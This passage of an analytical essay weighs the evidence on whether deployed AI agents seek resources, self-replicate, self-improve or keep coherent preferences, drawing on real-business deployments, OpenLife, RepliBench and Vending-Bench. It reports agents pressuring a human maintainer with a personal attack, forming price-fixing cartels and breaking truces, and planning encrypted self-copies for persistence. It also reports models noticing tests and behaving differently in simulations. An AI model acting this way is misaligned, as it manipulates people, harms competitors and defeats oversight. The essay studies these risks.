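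An experiment with the invoice agent could distinguish a suppressed tendency from one that the agent never learned or just doesn't mention. Researchers would first ask the agent whether it would want to keep a spare server after finishing its work. They would then give it the invoices and a spare server, without saying what to do with the server afterwards. Finally, they would train it on examples in which an agent keeps servers it doesn't need, and count how few examples it takes before the agent keeps the server in half its runs.

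| What training has done | Answer when asked | Behaviour with a spare server | Effect of a few bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed a tendency to keep servers | No | Returns it | Soon keeps servers |
| Never taught the tendency | No | Returns it | Changes slowly |
| Taught the agent only to deny it | No | Keeps it | None needed |

To judge what counts as "soon" or "slowly", the researchers could compare the agent with a second one that was pre-trained on text without stories of people or machines hoarding resources, then given the same assistant training. Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI in much the same way. If the ordinary agent needed 50 examples and the filtered one needed 500, the ordinary agent probably had a tendency that its assistant training was holding back. The ordinary agent might also learn faster because it knows more about servers. To check, the researchers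 could teach both agents an unrelated habit, such as saving a duplicate of every log file, and see whether the ordinary agent learned that faster too.

They would also need to run every test twice, once with a product's usual system prompt and once with only a description of the task. If an agent returned the server under the product's prompt but kept it when the prompt described only the invoices, the product's instructions would be suppressing a tendency to keep it. Anyone able to change the prompt could then remove the restraint without retraining the model.

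## Do current deployments give models a real chance?

The absence of a drive is informative only where an agent could have acted on it. An agent with no money and no account to charge, for example, can't rent a spare server even if it is inclined to. To accumulate resources, an agent needs a way to buy or take them, somewhere to keep them and some later use for them. To improve itself, it must be able to make lasting changes to its tools, instructions or weights. To fix inconsistencies in its preferences, it needs to make repeated choices with something at stake and remember what it chose before. As of late 2026, some deployed agents meet several of these conditions, but few meet them all.

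### Money and cloud accounts

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, puts agents in charge of real businesses. Its agent Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, received $21,000 to run a café that opened in Stockholm in April 2026. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. An earlier agent, Claudius, had less freedom. It ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom with $1,000 and a limit of $80 per order, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

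Other agents control funds without anyone approving each payment. In Spore.fun, a cryptocurrency experiment that began in December 2024, each agent issues its own token and pays for its computing from the proceeds. Hu and Rong (2025) report in *Spore in the Wild* that the original agent had $114,072 in its wallet in May 2025. A program called Automaton gives an agent a wallet it can use to rent machines, pay for a model and register web domains without a human account. According to BestHub's *Automaton*, more than 18,000 of these agents registered within days of the program's launch.

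Money alone doesn't give an agent access to everything online, because most services are designed for human customers. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks. Phone checks, CAPTCHAs and unreliable logins repeatedly obstructed the agents, and people had to create accounts for them.

### Memory and unsupervised time

The OpenLife agents had unusually good memories. After about ten weeks, one agent's memory linked 2,690 facts, events and names, and the agents could rewrite the files that defined their identity and behavior for each new session. Andon's agents remember much less. Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of the text the model can read at one time. Luna, a Claude agent that manages Andon's shop in San Francisco, forgot a policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).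 Poor memory makes it harder for an agent to build up reserves, because it can lose track of what it owns.

A language model does nothing between runs, so its opportunities to act unprompted depend on how often the software runs it. OpenLife's software ran the agents on a schedule even when nobody had written to them, and later let them choose the interval. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. But people reviewed and carried out its decision to dismiss a worker, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, notes that agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts. An agent's idleness is some evidence that it lacks the drive, but only if the software was running it at the time.

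Some agents have used their freedom aggressively. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that proposed a change to a public software library. When a human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent was trying to influence one person to get a single contribution accepted.

### Copies and weights

An agent doesn't need its own weights to make a second agent. It can copy its instructions, memory and tools to another machine and pay for access to the same model. Spore.fun's agents produced 13 descendants this way. But a programmed rule triggered each copy when the market value of the parent's token passed $500,000, so the copying isn't evidence of what the model was inclined to do. The OpenLife agents devised a scheme in which an encrypted copy of an agent could move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host had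 failed, but their project had made their own persistence the overriding goal.

Copying or retraining the weights is much harder. Companies run their leading models on their own computers, and an agent in an ordinary deployment receives only the model's output. An agent that uses an openly published model may have easier access to the weights. One OpenLife agent ran on a local copy of Google's Gemma 4, but retraining a model usually takes much more computing power than running it.

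The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the abilities a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, setting up a copy on other computers and keeping it running. In early 2025, the five models tested succeeded on many of these components but struggled to pass identity checks, and the researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that several of the abilities were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments.

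RepliBench replaces real cloud providers and payment services with simulated ones where possible, and AISI does not claim that a model that can do each part could do the whole. If a model managed each of four stages 80% of the time, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. But the latest of these results date from the third quarter of 2025, about four doublings ago at the pace METR reports for time horizons, so today's models may be able to do what earlier ones could not. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes in a summary of the report that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate.

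### Agents told to make money

Several groups have given agents money and an open-ended goal. These deployments come close to natural experiments on resource-seeking, but in nearly every case seeking gain was already part of the assigned task.

| Agents | Real money? | What the setup asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Mona's café | Yes | Run a profitable café |
| Luna's shop | Yes | Turn a profit |
| Vending-Bench | No | Finish with as much money as possible |
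| Spore.fun | Yes | Raise a token's value or self-destruct |
| Automaton | Yes | Earn enough to pay for its own computing |
| OpenLife | Yes | No assigned task, but an empty budget counted as death |

The money these agents earn is therefore not evidence of an unrequested drive. Their failures are more useful as evidence. By May 2026 Mona had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Luna's shop was also losing money quickly in September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

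If agents can't make money when told to, we shouldn't conclude much from other agents not getting rich unasked. Researchers have to look for even clumsy attempts to acquire resources, but they can't treat every surplus as an attempt. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on its menu used. This was far more than its task needed, but an Andon employee attributed it to forgotten orders.

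OpenLife gave its agents the most freedom. The underlying software included an instruction not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". Masumori and colleagues deleted it and told each agent that it was artificial life. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, although other changes to the system may have contributed. The agents tried to earn money and mostly failed. None could cover its costs from the initial $600 balance, so the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned was $5, from selling a book of essays. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

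Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. This is fairly good evidence against a strong drive in these models, which had a reason to pursue money and no instruction against doing so. But people monitored the agents and could stop any of them. The researchers also found that the models were much worse at identifying problems whose solution would help them persist than at solving problems people gave them, which supports the capability explanation.

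Agents seek control more readily in simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending machine company for a simulated year, and in one version models compete with each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a rival into a dependent customer so it could dictate the rival's prices. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. A gap that large would arise about 10% of the time if the two models were equally prone to collude.

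A plan to control a competitor's supplies is close to what Omohundro would expect of a maximizer, and the models had been instructed to maximize. Even so, models given the same aim behaved differently. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices. Andon found power-seeking in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, hardly any in Opus 4.8, and then more again in Fable 5. A tendency that nearly disappears and then returns between successive models from one developer probably depends a good deal on training.

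The behaviour also brought no consistent advantage. Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a later competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces with its rivals.

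### What zero cases can rule out

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each of the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. A clean record of this kind is compatible with a surprisingly high rate. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably open, which is approximately

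p = 3/n

For 168 runs, this is about 1.8%. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 18,000 cases. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, at the same level of confidence, researchers would need about three million runs with no cases.

The relevant number of runs is often smaller than the total. The official procedure was blocked in 21 runs, and seeing no cases in those runs is still consistent with a rate of up to about 13%.

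Runs of the same task also tend to give similar results. If nothing in a task prompts a model to show the behavior being tested, running it 24 times adds little to running it once. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 24 runs per task and ρ at 0.2, the 168 runs would count as only 30 independent runs, and the upper limit would rise to about 10%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a similar correction when they compared the two Gemini models with the other eight. The shortcut rates differed by 14.8 percentage points, and resampling the tasks gave an interval from 5.2 to 26.6.

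Deployments produce far more runs than experiments do, but in most of them an agent has little to gain and nobody checks closely. Suppose that 1% of a million runs offer a real chance to keep something, that agents take 1% of those chances, and that someone examines 1% of the runs carefully enough to notice. There would be about 100 cases, and people would find one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

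### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would also produce a clean record. Few agents in the shortcut experiment wrote that they were in a test, though others may have noticed without writing it down. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned in one run that if it broke the policy, "I'd fail an alignment test".

If a model recognised half of its 168 runs as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only 84 runs would be informative, and the upper limit would double to 3.6%. The problem is worse if models most easily recognise the tests with the greatest temptation, which matter most. They might, because a prominent shortcut beside a blocked procedure may look more like a test than a routine job does.

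Models can also behave worse when they recognize that they are in a simulation. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. It also fixed prices, but may therefore be less willing to do so against real competitors. It still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an act would be than on how easily someone could detect it. If so, the fact that a model avoids easily detected misconduct would be weak evidence that it avoids misconduct that is harder to detect.

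Deployments in real businesses, such as Mona's, avoid part of this problem because the suppliers and customers exist. But the agents may still know that they are in an experiment. Masumori and colleagues did not hide their project from the OpenLife agents, and some of the agents discussed the research and proposed changes to it.

### Where absence counts, drive by drive

Few agents have been found keeping small surpluses such as a spare server, which is evidence that most models have no strong tendency to do so. Many agents now have a login, a budget and enough working time to rent a second server and keep it. A forgotten server keeps producing bills, so its owner is likely to notice eventually, as the programmer with the $812 Codex bill did. The evidence is weaker for passwords and administrator accounts, which cost nothing to keep and can go unnoticed for months.

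The absence of large, long-term accumulation is much weaker evidence that models lack a drive to acquire. To accumulate that much, an agent would need to remember its holdings, deal with suppliers that expect a person, and work for weeks without anyone stopping it. The agents that came closest to these conditions had instructions or incentives to earn money, and most couldn't earn enough to cover their costs. A model with a strong drive to accumulate wealth might look much the same as one without it, apart from its failed attempts.

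Whether deployed models have a real chance to improve themselves depends on the method. Programming agents can often edit their own tools and instructions, and TBPN Digest (2026) reports that Automaton agents can edit their code and upgrade their model. The lack of known cases in which an agent did this unasked is therefore some evidence against a strong drive, but it is limited because many deployments erase the changes and few people look for them. The lack of cases in which a model retrained itself is almost no evidence, since hardly any deployed agents can access their own weights. The July agents, which had administrator access at OpenAI, are a partial exception, but they were occupied with trying to pass a test.

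Researchers can test coherence without giving a model special access, because they can offer any model a long series of choices. Imperfect coherence in those tests is direct evidence about current models. It is harder to judge whether models would repair their own preferences, since a model that keeps no memory between sessions can't discover that it has been losing money for weeks. Claudius, which ran a shop at Anthropic, was at least warned. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube, and one of them pointed out that it was giving an employee discount when nearly all its customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point, but Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes. These losses came from persuasion, not from a cycle in its preferences, but they are the kind of repeated, avoidable loss that Omohundro expected a capable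 system to correct.
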